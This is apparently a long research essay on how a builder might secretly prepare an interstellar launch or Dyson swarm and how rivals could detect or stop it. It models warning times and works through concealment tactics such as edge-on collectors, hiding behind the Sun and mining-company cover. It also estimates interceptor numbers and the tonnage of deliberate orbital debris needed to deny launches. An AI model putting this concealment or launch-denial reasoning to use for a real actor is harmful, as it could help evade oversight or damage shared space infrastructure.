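On 2 January 2025 the Minor Planet Center (MPC) mistakenly announced Elon Musk's Tesla Roadster as a new near-Earth asteroid, 2018 CN41. The car was still attached to the upper stage of the Falcon Heavy rocket that had launched it in February 2018, and its orbit came within 240,000 kilometres of the Earth. The MPC retracted the announcement 16 hours and 21 minutes after making it (The Watchers, 2025).

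The discoverer, a Turkish amateur whom Astronomy calls "G.", had written software to search the MPC's archive for objects that several telescopes had recorded but nobody had linked. After the MPC accepted his find, he saw the orbit plotted in three dimensions and thought it looked like a spacecraft's route to Mars, except that it went slightly too far. He compared the object's close approaches with the dates of known missions and found no match, so he asked on a mailing list, where McDowell quickly recognised the Falcon Heavy stage.

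The MPC had labelled the car correctly in 2018, but its several checks against this kind of error all failed for the later observations. A program called sat_id, which compares new objects with known satellites, did not find the Roadster. Reviewers then missed it because it orbits the Sun, unlike most satellites, and because a test flight with no destination had left it on an odd path. The MPC's director called this a rare combination of factors, but the MPC had made similar mistakes before. In 2007 it gave an asteroid designation to Rosetta, a famous European comet mission, and between 2020 and 2022 it listed at least four more pieces of space hardware as asteroids, including craft on their way to Mercury and to Jupiter's Trojan asteroids.

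None of these objects was secret. McDowell could identify the Roadster because its launch was widely watched and NASA already had its trajectory in a public database. If the owner had kept the launch secret, nobody on the mailing list would have had a known trajectory to compare with the orbit, and 2018 CN41 might still be listed as an asteroid.

A suspicious rival could test whether an object is a rock by tracking its path, because the slight pressure of sunlight moves thin, light objects far more than rocks. By a rough calculation, sunlight would push a sheet of aluminium one millimetre thick about 5,700 kilometres off its expected path in a month. From a distance of 1 AU, that is a shift of about eight arcseconds, which is easy to measure. The owner could cancel the drift with thrusters or leave the sheets attached to an asteroid. The rival would also need a reason to examine that object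 more closely than the hundreds of thousands of others.

### The rocket stage that changed nationality

Catalina found the other famous case on 14 March 2015 and gave it the temporary name WE0913A. An astronomer in Brazil noticed that it was orbiting the Earth, which suggested that it was man-made. Gray proposed that it came from the launch of DSCOVR, a US satellite launched on a SpaceX Falcon 9 a month earlier. The brightness was about right, and when he ran the orbit backwards, the object passed the Moon two days after that launch. He had no trajectory for DSCOVR, but others accepted his answer.

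In January 2022 Gray announced that the object would hit the Moon on 4 March, and some people criticised SpaceX for littering. On 12 February Jon Giorgini of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote to him that DSCOVR had not gone particularly close to the Moon. Gray then looked for earlier launches that might fit, and the best candidate was Chang'e 5-T1, a Chinese test mission that had left for the Moon on 23 October 2014. WE0913A's orbit, traced further back, passed the Moon on 28 October and began just above the atmosphere about half an hour after the Chinese launch, on a path leading away from the launch site. An amateur radio satellite attached to the same booster had a very similar orbit. Students at the University of Arizona also found that the object reflected light like a Chinese booster and unlike a Falcon 9.

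China rejected this. According to David (2022) in *Moon mystery*, a foreign ministry spokesperson said on 21 February that the stage had burned up in the atmosphere. Gray suspected an honest mix-up with Chang'e 5, a separate 2020 mission whose booster did burn up. The US military's catalogue added to the confusion by listing the 2014 booster as having re-entered in October 2015. Gray thought that date was only a forecast based on tracking from shortly after launch, and the squadron that keeps the catalogue later changed the date to 4 March 2022.

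The object hit the Moon on schedule, and NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter later photographed the site about 7.5 kilometres from where one careful prediction had placed it. The impact left two craters instead of the expected one. The likely cause is additional mass at the front of the stage, but the only equipment publicly known to be there weighed at most 14 kilograms, too little to explain the second crater. So outsiders knew the stage's owner, rocket type and launch time, but still did not know everything it was carrying.

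Attribution also worked here because the object came from Earth. Its orbit led back to a launch that China had announced, from a known site, on a rocket with a published manual. Once factories in space build their own hardware, an orbit might lead back only to an asteroid where several companies have mines.

### Could someone hide it on purpose?

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, argues that an actor could start building a Dyson swarm in secret. His essay is about capturing the Sun's energy, but the same mines and collectors could be used to power an interstellar launch. He suggests that the builder could pose as an asteroid mining company for years. The collectors might be only millimetres thick, so they would be nearly invisible if kept edge-on to the Earth. Or the builder could work on an asteroid on the far side of the Sun, where the glare would hide the work.

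Stone is only about 20% sure that anyone could manage this, "and if so, not for long". He does not derive the figure from a model, so it is best read as an informed guess. He still worries because, in his model of a growing swarm, the first mover's collecting area grows to about 80 times its original size in four years. A rival who finds out at that point has to start with 80 times the investment to catch up.

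A flat collector would be hard to detect from near the Earth if it kept its edge turned towards the Earth, and it need not lose much sunlight. With its edge to the Earth, a collector of one square kilometre that shared the Earth's orbit but ran 60 degrees ahead would still receive 87% of the sunlight it would get by facing the Sun. To stay below the detection limit of NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope, it would have to stay within about one degree of edge-on, which engineers could probably achieve.

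A second telescope, far from the Earth, would reveal the collector. An instrument like NEO Surveyor placed another 60 degrees ahead would see most of the collector's surface, and the heat reaching it would be roughly 35 to 90 times its detection limit. Tilting the collector differently would not help if the collector, the telescopes and the Sun all lay in the plane of the Earth's orbit. A flat panel is edge-on to two telescopes at once only if it lies in a plane that contains both, and here that plane would also contain the Sun, so the panel would collect no power. A collector on a steeply tilted orbit could stay edge-on to both telescopes and still collect power, but it could not also hide from a third telescope out of line with the other two.

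The far side of the Sun is a good hiding place for the same reason, but only while all the telescopes are near the Earth. NEO Surveyor cannot point close enough to the Sun to see the far half of the Earth's orbit. An asteroid at an average distance of 1.01 AU takes about 67 years to drift once around that orbit relative to the Earth. It would be out of view for about half of that time, which is far longer than any builder would need.

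But from 120 degrees ahead of the Earth on its orbit, the point directly behind the Sun is only 1 AU away and well clear of the glare. A telescope like NEO Surveyor could easily detect a one-gigawatt plant there, and three such telescopes spaced evenly around the Earth's orbit could watch all of it. Current spacecraft can reach those positions. By 2011, NASA's two STEREO solar observatories had moved far enough ahead of and behind the Earth to see the far side of the Sun. A builder behind the Sun would also need relay satellites to communicate with the Earth, and its supply ships would have to leave the hidden region to make deliveries.

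Posing as a mining company is the hardest of the three to counter with telescopes, because the builder doesn't need to hide its equipment. Stone points out that it could openly keep its collectors near the asteroid and say that they power the mine. Mining companies already have reasons to be secretive. AstroForge, a US startup that hopes to mine platinum-group metals, at first planned to keep its probe's target asteroid secret so that competitors could not get there first. McDowell objected, and in January 2025 the company voluntarily named the target, 2022 OB5.

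The mining story is harder to believe for a large launch. The collectors for a thousand-probe fleet would supply about 29 terawatts of useful power. If all of it went into mining and processing, the mine would get through about 11 billion tonnes of rock a year, equivalent to eleven asteroids a kilometre across, and rivals could reasonably ask where all that material was going. A single probe wouldn't raise that question, because the 270 gigawatts needed to take apart one such asteroid in ten years could also bring a one-tonne probe to 0.1c in under six weeks, using a launcher running at 50% efficiency.

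A commenter on Stone's essay doubted that the builder could get that far in secret. Most of the necessary technology does not exist, the groups working on its parts are small, separate and short of money, and closing the gap quickly would take a research effort bigger than Apollo, which would be "the opposite of discreet". This argument is convincing if the builder starts from today's industry. It is weaker if advanced AI does much of the research inside a data centre, though the builder would still have to test the hardware somewhere. It hardly applies if self-replicating factories become ordinary commercial products, because the builder can then buy what it needs.

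### Ordinary projects as cover

Companies are already proposing space industry on a scale that would provide good cover for launch preparations. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centres in Earth orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) repeats the company's description of the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the full power of its star. In a longer quotation of the same sentence in Fortune (2026), the company also promises humanity a "multi-planetary future amongst the stars".

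The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* notes that the decision covers only certain radio links, with further conditions on debris. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by November 2040. About 17,000 satellites operate today. SpaceX hopes to beat these deadlines, and CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that it told investors deployment could begin as early as 2028. Blue Origin has also applied for approval of orbital data centres, and its application was still pending when Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) appeared.

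New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* puts the peak power of each satellite at up to 250 kilowatts. A million of them would have up to 250 gigawatts, more than the 170 gigawatts that a perfectly efficient launcher would need to bring a one-tonne probe to 0.1c in a month. A realistic bank of lasers would need about 14 times as much power as the constellation has, so the same electricity could launch a probe of roughly 70 kilograms. Nothing suggests that SpaceX plans to launch one, and the lasers on these satellites are for sending data. But a company could legally build a power supply big enough for a small interstellar launch, and would have a good commercial reason to do so.

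Starmind could also hide traffic. Converge Digest reported that SpaceX's filing lists orbits around the Sun among the places where the company may leave old satellites. If SpaceX sent even 1% of a million satellites there, rivals would have 10,000 more objects to track in a region where nobody has to report positions.

The Moon may offer similar cover. *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* (David) describes Musk's February 2026 proposal for lunar factories that would build AI satellites and an electromagnetic launcher that would throw them into deep space. Musk claimed this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year. At that rate, one year's production would have 17 to 35 times the power needed for the thousand-probe fleet. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Musk presented the factories to investors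 in August. According to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026), SpaceX was competing in November for a share of NASA's $10 billion in Moon base contracts.

None of these factories exists, but the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed such a launcher in 1974. He and his colleagues later used prototypes to show that a 160-metre track could throw material off the lunar surface, and they thought a version several kilometres long could deliver 600,000 tons a year. Military interest is more recent. In 2023 Robert Peterkin of General Atomics wrote a report for the US Air Force's research office on how lunar launchers could serve national security and economic growth.

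Large public plans do not necessarily alarm competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reported that Amazon, which has its own satellite business, called SpaceX's plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to reject the application. The objections recorded in the filing concern collisions, failed disposal and falling debris, not the purpose of so much power. A foreign government might find the same documents much more alarming because of their references to the stars. Rivals could therefore overlook preparations for a real interstellar launch because the company had always talked about the stars, or mistake an ordinary data centre for the start of one.

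### What would set a launch apart

Speed most clearly distinguishes an interstellar launcher from a lunar one. A lunar launcher must accelerate its payload to about 2.4 kilometres a second to escape the Moon, while an interstellar launcher must reach about 30,000 kilometres a second for 0.1c. At 100 times Earth's gravity, the lunar track would be about three kilometres long and the interstellar track 460 million kilometres, three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Even the 460,000-kilometre design, which uses much higher acceleration, has no plausible use inside the solar system.

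Laser arrays are more ambiguous, since people might use smaller ones to beam power or push cargo to Mars. An interstellar launch needs larger optics because the beam has to stay focused on the sail over a much longer distance. A sail that takes a month to reach 0.1c travels about 260 AU in that time. With infrared light at one micrometre, the array and the sail would each have to be roughly ten kilometres across, though a larger sail would allow a smaller array. By the same calculation, a beam to Mars needs optics less than a kilometre across.

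| What rivals see | Ordinary explanation | What would point to an interstellar launch |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or lunar mines | Metals, fuel, building material | Far more material going in than any known product accounts for |
| Large areas of collectors | Data centres, beamed power | Much more power than the known users need |
| Electromagnetic launcher | Moving cargo at a few kilometres a second | A barrel hundreds of thousands of kilometres long |
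| Laser array | Communication, power, travel to the planets | Optics kilometres across, able to hold a beam on one point among the stars |
| Self-replicating machines | Cheaper mining and construction | Small sealed copies with dust shields and engines for braking |
| Test flights | Missions to the outer planets | Speeds of hundreds or thousands of kilometres a second |

The mines and collectors would probably come first, and they reveal the least about the project's purpose. The launcher would be much better evidence, but a careful builder would leave it until late. The builder could also make a laser array from many separate satellites and keep them apart until shortly before the launch. Rivals would then see many ordinary-looking spacecraft until the move into formation revealed their purpose.

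Heat might help rivals identify a laser array in that last phase. Unlike a data centre, a working laser array sends a large part of its power away in the beam. If rivals know the area of the collectors, they can estimate how much heat the site should give off and look for a shortfall. If the collectors are one-third efficient and the lasers one-half, about a sixth of the absorbed sunlight would leave in the beam instead of as heat. The shortfall exists only while the lasers are firing, so a long test at high power would be the best opportunity to detect it before the launch.

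The probe would be the most direct evidence for rivals and the hardest to find. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that a replicator could weigh 30 grams, a builder could develop it in an ordinary laboratory. Rivals would need an informant or inspection rights to learn that it existed.

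## How much warning would rivals have?

Recognising the project's purpose is only useful if there is still time to stop it. That depends on how much the builder's industry has left to grow and how quickly it grows. If its capacity doubles every T years, a simple estimate of the warning time is

W = T × log₂(N/D)

where D is the capacity at which rivals recognise the project and N is the capacity at which they can no longer stop it. Capacity can mean power or collector area, as long as D and N use the same measure. The logarithm counts the doublings between them. Recognition at one millionth of the critical level leaves about 20 doublings, and recognition at one hundredth leaves about 6.6.

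Rivals need some of this time to respond, so the table subtracts 15.5 months: three to confirm what they have found, three to decide what to do, six to prepare and three and a half to travel from the Earth to Mercury on a low-energy path. The travel time follows from orbital mechanics, but the other three figures are only illustrative.

| Doubling time | Recognised at | Gross warning | Left after a 15.5-month response |
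|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | One millionth | 100 years | 98 years |
| Five years | One hundredth | 33 years | 32 years |
| One year | One millionth | 20 years | 19 years |
| One year | One hundredth | 6.6 years | 5.4 years |
| One month | One millionth | 20 months | 4.4 months |
| One month | One hundredth | 6.6 months | None (9 months too late) |

With yearly doubling, these rivals could recognise the project as late as when it reached 41% of the critical level and still arrive in time. With monthly doubling, they would have to recognise it by the time it reached about one 46,000th of that level. Better telescopes add less warning time when growth is faster. Being able to recognise a project at a tenth of the size previously needed always adds 3.3 doublings, but that gives 17 years of extra warning in the slowest case and about 100 days in the fastest.

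### What to put into the model

Nobody knows what the doubling time would be. Binder (2026) estimated it for industry on Earth in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. These figures assume that robots can already do all the work, and they do not cover industry in space.

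Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the current doubling time of robot production at about three years on average across all types, but six months for humanoids. The current supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which humanoids would reach in about five doublings, or two and a half years, at the present rate. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit.

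*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a slower space-based plan, in which a base on Mars builds the collectors and keeps adding electromagnetic launchers. Setting up the base would take two launch windows, or four years. The whole project would take about fifty years to supply as much power as the world used in 2019, roughly three-fifths of what the thousand-probe fleet would need. Rivals could miss the first few decades and still have years to respond.

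The choice of N matters as much as the doubling time. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a space civilisation that generates 5 to 10 petawatts (a petawatt is 10¹⁵ watts) and is still 30 to 33 doublings away from a full Dyson sphere. Even 5 petawatts is about 170 times the useful power needed for the thousand-probe fleet, so the builder would have passed the fleet's requirement seven or eight doublings earlier. Rivals who treated the sphere as the critical level might think they still had thirty years left at yearly doubling.

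The builder's industry might become able to defend itself before it can launch. Rivals would then have to act before that point, so they would have less warning than an estimate based on launch power suggests.

### How quickly a first mover pulls ahead

Jordan Stone, whose essay raised the possibility of a secret Dyson swarm, also estimated what it would cost a rival to start late. He points out that in the Mercury plan, the builder mines 99% of the material in the last 4 of 31 years. In his own example, the first mover grows 80-fold in four years and 150-fold in five. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival that noticed after four years would need $40 billion to match it.

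We can check these numbers against Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. One square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun supplies enough power to mine and launch the material for about 135 more square kilometres each year. With the five-year delay before that rock becomes working collectors, the working area A(t) at time t, in years, grows as

dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

Once growth settles into a steady exponential with rate λ, the equation becomes λ = 135e^(−5λ), which gives λ ≈ 0.98 per year. The doubling time is ln 2/λ, or about eight and a half months.

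Each collector takes five years to build, but a finished one produces enough material for several hundred more in the next five years. Once growth is steady, the collector area grows about 140-fold every five years, so its doubling time is much shorter than the build time.

Calculating from the length of the whole project gives a similar answer. Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 31 years for the mining, and turning the last load into collectors takes another five, so the average doubling takes about eight months. At that rate, the swarm doubles six times in four years, and the last six doublings account for about 98% of the material, close to Stone's 99%.

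Stone's growth figures are also plausible. The equation gives about 50-fold growth in four years and 140-fold in five, compared with his 80 and 150. But these results apply only once growth is steady. A builder starting with a single square kilometre of panels would have no new collectors for the first five years. After four years it would still be processing material for about 540 square kilometres, so a rival that counted only working collectors would badly underestimate the builder's lead.

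The $40 billion is $500 million multiplied by 80. It assumes that the second mover pays the same price per square kilometre, gets the same return and has no space industry of its own. A large mining company might already have most of what it needed. More importantly, Stone's estimate is the cost of matching the builder's collectors. A rival that wants to stop a launch does not have to match them, and might spend much less.

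A head start of a given length gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. If production doubled every eight months, the same head start would give it eight times as much. If both sides grow at the same rate, that ratio stays the same until the leader runs short of material, sunlight or ways to get rid of heat.

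### The heat objection to the Mercury plan

Heat would probably prevent anyone from taking Mercury apart in 31 years as described. Most of the mining power ends up as heat on or near the planet, and the surface has to radiate it away. The blogger thequantummilkman calculated in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be at about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The highest known melting point of any material is around 4,000 K, and much of the planet would melt at about 2,000 K.

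The highest temperature that the machinery can survive therefore limits the mining power. If P is the power that the surface can radiate, then

P = σAT⁴

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, A is Mercury's surface area and T, in this formula only, is the temperature. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. thequantummilkman generously assumes that half of the power does this work and half becomes heat. On that assumption, the job would take about 53 years at 4,000 K, 850 years at 2,000 K and 13,600 years at 1,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg put only a tenth of the power into lifting rock. If the rest became heat on the surface, each of these times would be nine times as long.

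The builder would reach the heat limit around two decades into the project. Mining would then continue at a roughly constant rate instead of doubling, giving rivals worried about a complete swarm decades or centuries more warning. But the limit would come far too late to delay a smaller launch. Even at 1,000 K, Mercury could radiate more than 100,000 times the useful power the thousand-probe fleet needs.

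A builder could also avoid much of the problem by making lighter collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors average half a millimetre of iron, but they suggest using a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. If the collectors were 100 times lighter overall, the builder would need only about 1% of Mercury and 1.7% of the energy. At 2,000 K, the 850 years would fall to 14.

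Lighter collectors are the obvious solution to the heat problem, but they would also speed up early growth and so shorten the warning before the builder reached the heat limit. If each kilogram of rock made 100 times as much collector area, the equation would give a doubling time of less than five months, even with the same five-year build time.

Another solution is to mine asteroids, which are spread out and have much more surface area for their mass. thequantummilkman suggests switching to asteroids when Mercury gets too hot, or even starting with them. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so a full swarm built from it would need very light collectors, but a fleet would need far less material than the belt contains.

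### Growth that speeds up or slows down

The basic model assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If the time changes, the warning is the sum of the doublings still to come. Suppose each doubling takes q times as long as the one before. With n doublings left, the first of which takes T₀, the warning is

W = T₀ × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is 10% shorter (q = 0.9), twenty doublings take about 8.8 years instead of 20. The last doublings are the shortest, so rivals who do not recognise the project until it reaches one hundredth of the critical level have about 15 months left, compared with 6.6 years if every doubling took a year. If they recognised it at one millionth of the critical level, they would have about seven and a half years more. If each doubling is instead 10% longer than the last, twenty doublings take about 57 years.

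Rivals who extrapolate from early growth could be badly wrong in either direction. Binder expects a slow start because the economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build them quickly. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two to double again. After the first doubling, an observer who assumed the next five would also take four years each would expect 20 years of warning. If those doublings took two years each, the observer would have only ten.

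A bottleneck can have the opposite effect, as the gears for humanoid robots might. But rivals could not safely count on it lasting, because the builder has a strong reason to remove it and might do so out of sight. Rivals would do better to re-estimate the growth rate regularly from repeated observations. If an industry doubled every month, a telescope that returned to the same part of the sky every two weeks would find it almost 40% larger each time.

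### A launch that needs no large build-up

The model fails if the builder can launch before rivals recognise the project. N is then smaller than D, so the logarithm is negative and rivals get no warning.

This could happen early in the Mercury plan. Armstrong and Sandberg give the 15-tonne fusion probe about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly twice that of the whole thousand-probe fleet. If the launcher is 50% efficient, launching one such probe over a year takes 57 terawatts of useful power, or about 19,000 square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The collector area needs only 14 doublings to grow from the first square kilometre to that size. By the build-time equation, it would get there about 11 years after the first panels start work, with more than twenty years of construction still to go.

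The builder would have to stop expanding for that year and would need a suitable launcher. But rivals who waited until the swarm dimmed sunlight by 10 parts per million, about the limit of present instruments, would be some 24 doublings too late to catch the launch.

A small, slow probe would need even less power. An ordinary data-centre or mining business might already have enough to bring a one-tonne craft to 0.1c. The builder's capacity would then be above N for commercial reasons, so rivals could not tell from its growth that a launch was planned. They would get warning only when the builder started converting that industry into a launch array.

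In that case, the warning rivals get depends on how long it takes to build the launcher or bring separate laser satellites together, and the doubling time hardly matters. If the builder needed six months and rivals needed the 15.5 months assumed earlier, the rivals would be more than nine months too late. To act in time, they would have to start preparing before they had good evidence of a launch, so they would also end up preparing against many harmless projects.

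### Slow preparation and fast launch

In the Mercury plan, the builder mines for 31 years to prepare a launch that needs between 24 minutes and six hours of the Sun's output. Six hours is about 1/46,000 of the mining time. If the launchers could handle only 1% of the power, the six hours would become 25 days, still far less time than rivals would need to organise a response.

Distance makes a late response harder. Mercury is on average 0.39 AU from the Sun, so its light takes about 5 to 11.5 minutes to reach the Earth. When Mercury is farthest away, almost half of a 24-minute launch would be over before anyone on the Earth saw it begin. Light from the Kuiper belt, at 40 AU, takes about five and a half hours. Even an order sent at once from the Earth to a weapon near the launch site would arrive about eleven hours after the launch began.

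Spacecraft are much slower than light. The low-energy trip to Mercury takes about 105 days, and a good launch window opens roughly every 116 days. A craft averaging 30 kilometres a second would need more than six years to reach the Kuiper belt. During the trip to Mercury, an industry that doubles every year grows by 22%, but one that doubles every month grows about elevenfold. Rivals could therefore send a force large enough to stop the industry they had observed, but the industry could be far larger by the time the force arrived.

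A laser launch of one probe lasts longer, but interrupting it may not help much. A sail that reaches 0.1c after a month of steady acceleration gains about 41 kilometres per second every hour, so after roughly one hour it is moving fast enough to leave the solar system. If rivals stopped the lasers halfway through the month, the probe would already be travelling at 0.05c and could still reach the nearest star in about 85 years instead of 42.

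Rivals' last chance to stop a single probe probably comes close to the moment the lasers start. They could do slightly more against a mass launch, because they could stop the later probes. But the builder may need only one self-replicating probe to succeed, in which case rivals would have to stop every probe.

### When rivals are faster too

The 15.5-month response is too pessimistic if the same technology that speeds up the builder also speeds up its rivals. AI could shorten the analysis, and fast-growing factories could shorten the preparation. Some delays would remain, however. Suppose the response consists of a fixed delay F and c doublings of the rivals' own industry. The time left over is

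T × [log₂(N/D) − c] − F

if both sides have the same doubling time. When the part in brackets is positive, rivals can respond in time only if T is longer than F divided by that part.

For example, suppose rivals recognise the project at one hundredth of the critical level, take two doubling times to prepare, and then travel to Mercury for three and a half months. They would succeed if the doubling time were longer than about 23 days. If political leaders also took three months to decide, the doubling time would have to be longer than about six weeks, so rivals would be too late if the project doubled every month. Governments could avoid that delay by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a response, but that would make a mistake harder to correct.

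None of this helps a rival without the same technology. If only the builder has highly capable robots, its industry can grow quickly while everyone else still needs years to design and build a spacecraft. For those rivals, the model should use their present response times, not the builder's.

Differences in growth rate can also move the point of no return. If rivals can stop the project as long as their industry is larger, then N rises as they grow. If the builder doubles every eight months and its rivals double every twelve, its size relative to theirs doubles every 24 months. A builder that starts at one hundredth of their size would take about 13 years to catch up, compared with less than four and a half if they did not grow. This extra time would disappear if the builder could launch while it was still much smaller than its rivals.

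## What could rivals do to stop the preparations?

Having the larger economy does not help rivals unless they can reach the builder's machinery and destroy it faster than the builder replaces it. Suppose an attack leaves a fraction s of the builder's industry working, and what remains keeps growing at the old rate. The builder then loses

setback = T × log₂(1/s)

where T is the doubling time. Destroying 90% of the industry costs the builder 3.3 doublings, which is over three years if industry doubles yearly but only about 100 days if it doubles monthly. The formula covers things the builder has many of, such as collectors. A builder might have only one launcher, and losing it could cost more time than losing most of the collectors.

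The table runs from the most exposed stage to the least. Apart from the travel times, the entries are rough judgements.

| Stage | Travel time from Earth | Number of targets | Rebuilding | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and launch sites on Earth | Minutes to hours | Few launch sites, many factories | Months to years, less with capable robots | Very high if they belong to a nuclear power |
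| Traffic through low orbit | Minutes | One rocket at a time, or thousands of satellites | Quick if rockets are mass-produced | High, and debris harms everyone |
| Lunar bases | About three days | Few at first | Slow while the base needs supplies from Earth | High, though perhaps nobody dies in the attack |
| Asteroid or Mercury industry | 3.5 months to Mercury, over a year to most of the asteroid belt | One at first, later thousands | A few doubling times | Depends on what the builder can reach |
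| Partly built swarm | Months | Thousands to billions | A few doubling times, which may be short | Severe, since the builder may have more power than everyone else |

### Factories and launch sites on Earth

Until the builder can make everything in space, it has to launch equipment from a few well-known places on Earth. The investment firm a16z counts only 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American.

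A saboteur could also delay a launch by damaging the launch site. In 2026 an explosion damaged Blue Origin's site in Florida. According to OKDIARIO's *The US wants satellites to replace warning aircraft*, the company could repair the support tower without tearing it down, but parts with long delivery times can slow any rebuild.

Factories are harder to stop because there are more of them and they look like ordinary industry. If a rival destroys one, the builder still has the designs and can copy them to other sites, and robots that can build new factories can also repair damaged ones.

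The main obstacle to stopping the preparations is retaliation. If the builder is a nuclear-armed state, bombing its factories could start a nuclear war over a project whose purpose is still in doubt. A company is easier to stop, because its own government can close its launch site by withdrawing a licence. Foreign rivals might have more success pressing that government to act than attacking the site.

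### Shooting down rockets

Several states could already threaten rockets and satellites in low orbit. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* discusses a survey of 13 countries' abilities to attack or disrupt space systems. According to FAS's *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons need much the same technology, so a country that can build one already has much of what it needs to build the other.

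More ambitiously, rivals could keep interceptors in orbit permanently. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates how many the United States would need for its planned missile defence. In its model, an interceptor can reach any missile within the distance the interceptor can fly before the missile's engines stop, so the number needed falls with the square of the time available. The United States would need more than 5,000 interceptors flying at four kilometres a second to stop four missiles that burn for only 100 seconds, if detecting them and deciding to fire took 30 seconds.

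Space rockets are much easier targets because they burn for around eight minutes. Under the same assumptions, rivals would need only about 35 interceptors in orbit for each rocket launched at the same time, or about 3,500 to stop 100 rockets. The true number would be higher, since interceptors in the model reach full speed immediately, but stopping a few rockets this way looks far more practical than stopping a missile attack.

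The barrier would be expensive to maintain. Stein and colleagues expect about a fifth of the satellites to need replacing every year. They assume each interceptor would cost $1.3 million, which they consider unrealistically low, and the figures per interceptor in their survey of past estimates and projects go above $110 million. The builder could also attack the barrier. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study they cite estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. Cutting the decision time to 15 seconds would reduce the number of interceptors needed, but people would have no real chance to stop the system from firing on a peaceful launch.

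### Would accidental debris keep anyone on Earth?

Instead of targeting rockets, someone could fill low orbit with debris. Fin Moorhouse examines this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. His model gives the expected number of fatal collisions during one launch:

E[C] = nσvT

In this formula, n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends among them. The chance that the rocket gets through is e^(−E[C]).

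Moorhouse assumes that a rocket with an area of 100 square metres takes 500 seconds to cross a debris layer 1,000 kilometres thick. From the current rate of fatal hits on satellites, he estimates that about one rocket would be lost in two million launches (E[C] ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷). The risk is so small mainly because the rocket spends only minutes in the debris layer, rather than years like a satellite.

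That difference also explains why accidental debris would barely hinder departure. The usual worry is Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks it would more likely than not happen within about ten years of an industrial explosion if operators kept breaking disposal rules and nobody got much better at avoiding or removing debris. He puts the danger afterwards at 500,000 times today's level, assuming that far more mass is in orbit and that all of it has broken into fragments between one millimetre and one centimetre across, which are big enough to be dangerous and too small to track.

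Even then, E[C] is only 0.25, so about 78% of rockets would get through and a builder would need 28% more launches. A satellite in the same debris would face fatal hits at a rate of around 100 a year. Rivals who set off a chain reaction by destroying satellites would therefore lose much of their own surveillance while hardly delaying the builder.

### How much deliberate debris would it take?

Deliberate debris could be worse, because an attacker could launch it already broken into very small pieces. In Moorhouse's worst case, the debris is sand-like grains one millimetre across, spread evenly through the layer, and every hit is fatal. He estimates that E[C] is then about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per kilogram of debris.

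The tonnages he gives do not follow from this figure. It implies about 590 million kilograms, or 590,000 tonnes, for 100 expected collisions, but in the note he converts nearly the same number of kilograms into 58,000 tons. His figure for ten collisions has the same error. He estimates that about 40 launches of SpaceX's Starship, at 150 tonnes each, could carry the amount for ten collisions, but the number should be about 390.

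A second mistake partly offsets the first. Moorhouse takes vT as 1,000 kilometres, the thickness of the layer, when deriving the figure per kilogram. But the fragments move at about ten kilometres a second relative to the rocket, so over 500 seconds vT is about 5,000 kilometres. Correcting both mistakes roughly doubles the printed tonnages.

| Expected fatal collisions per launch | Printed in the note | Using its figure per kilogram | With both corrections | Starship launches, corrected |
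|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 tons | 59,000 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes | 80 |
| 100 | 58,000 tons | 590,000 tonnes | 120,000 tonnes | 800 |

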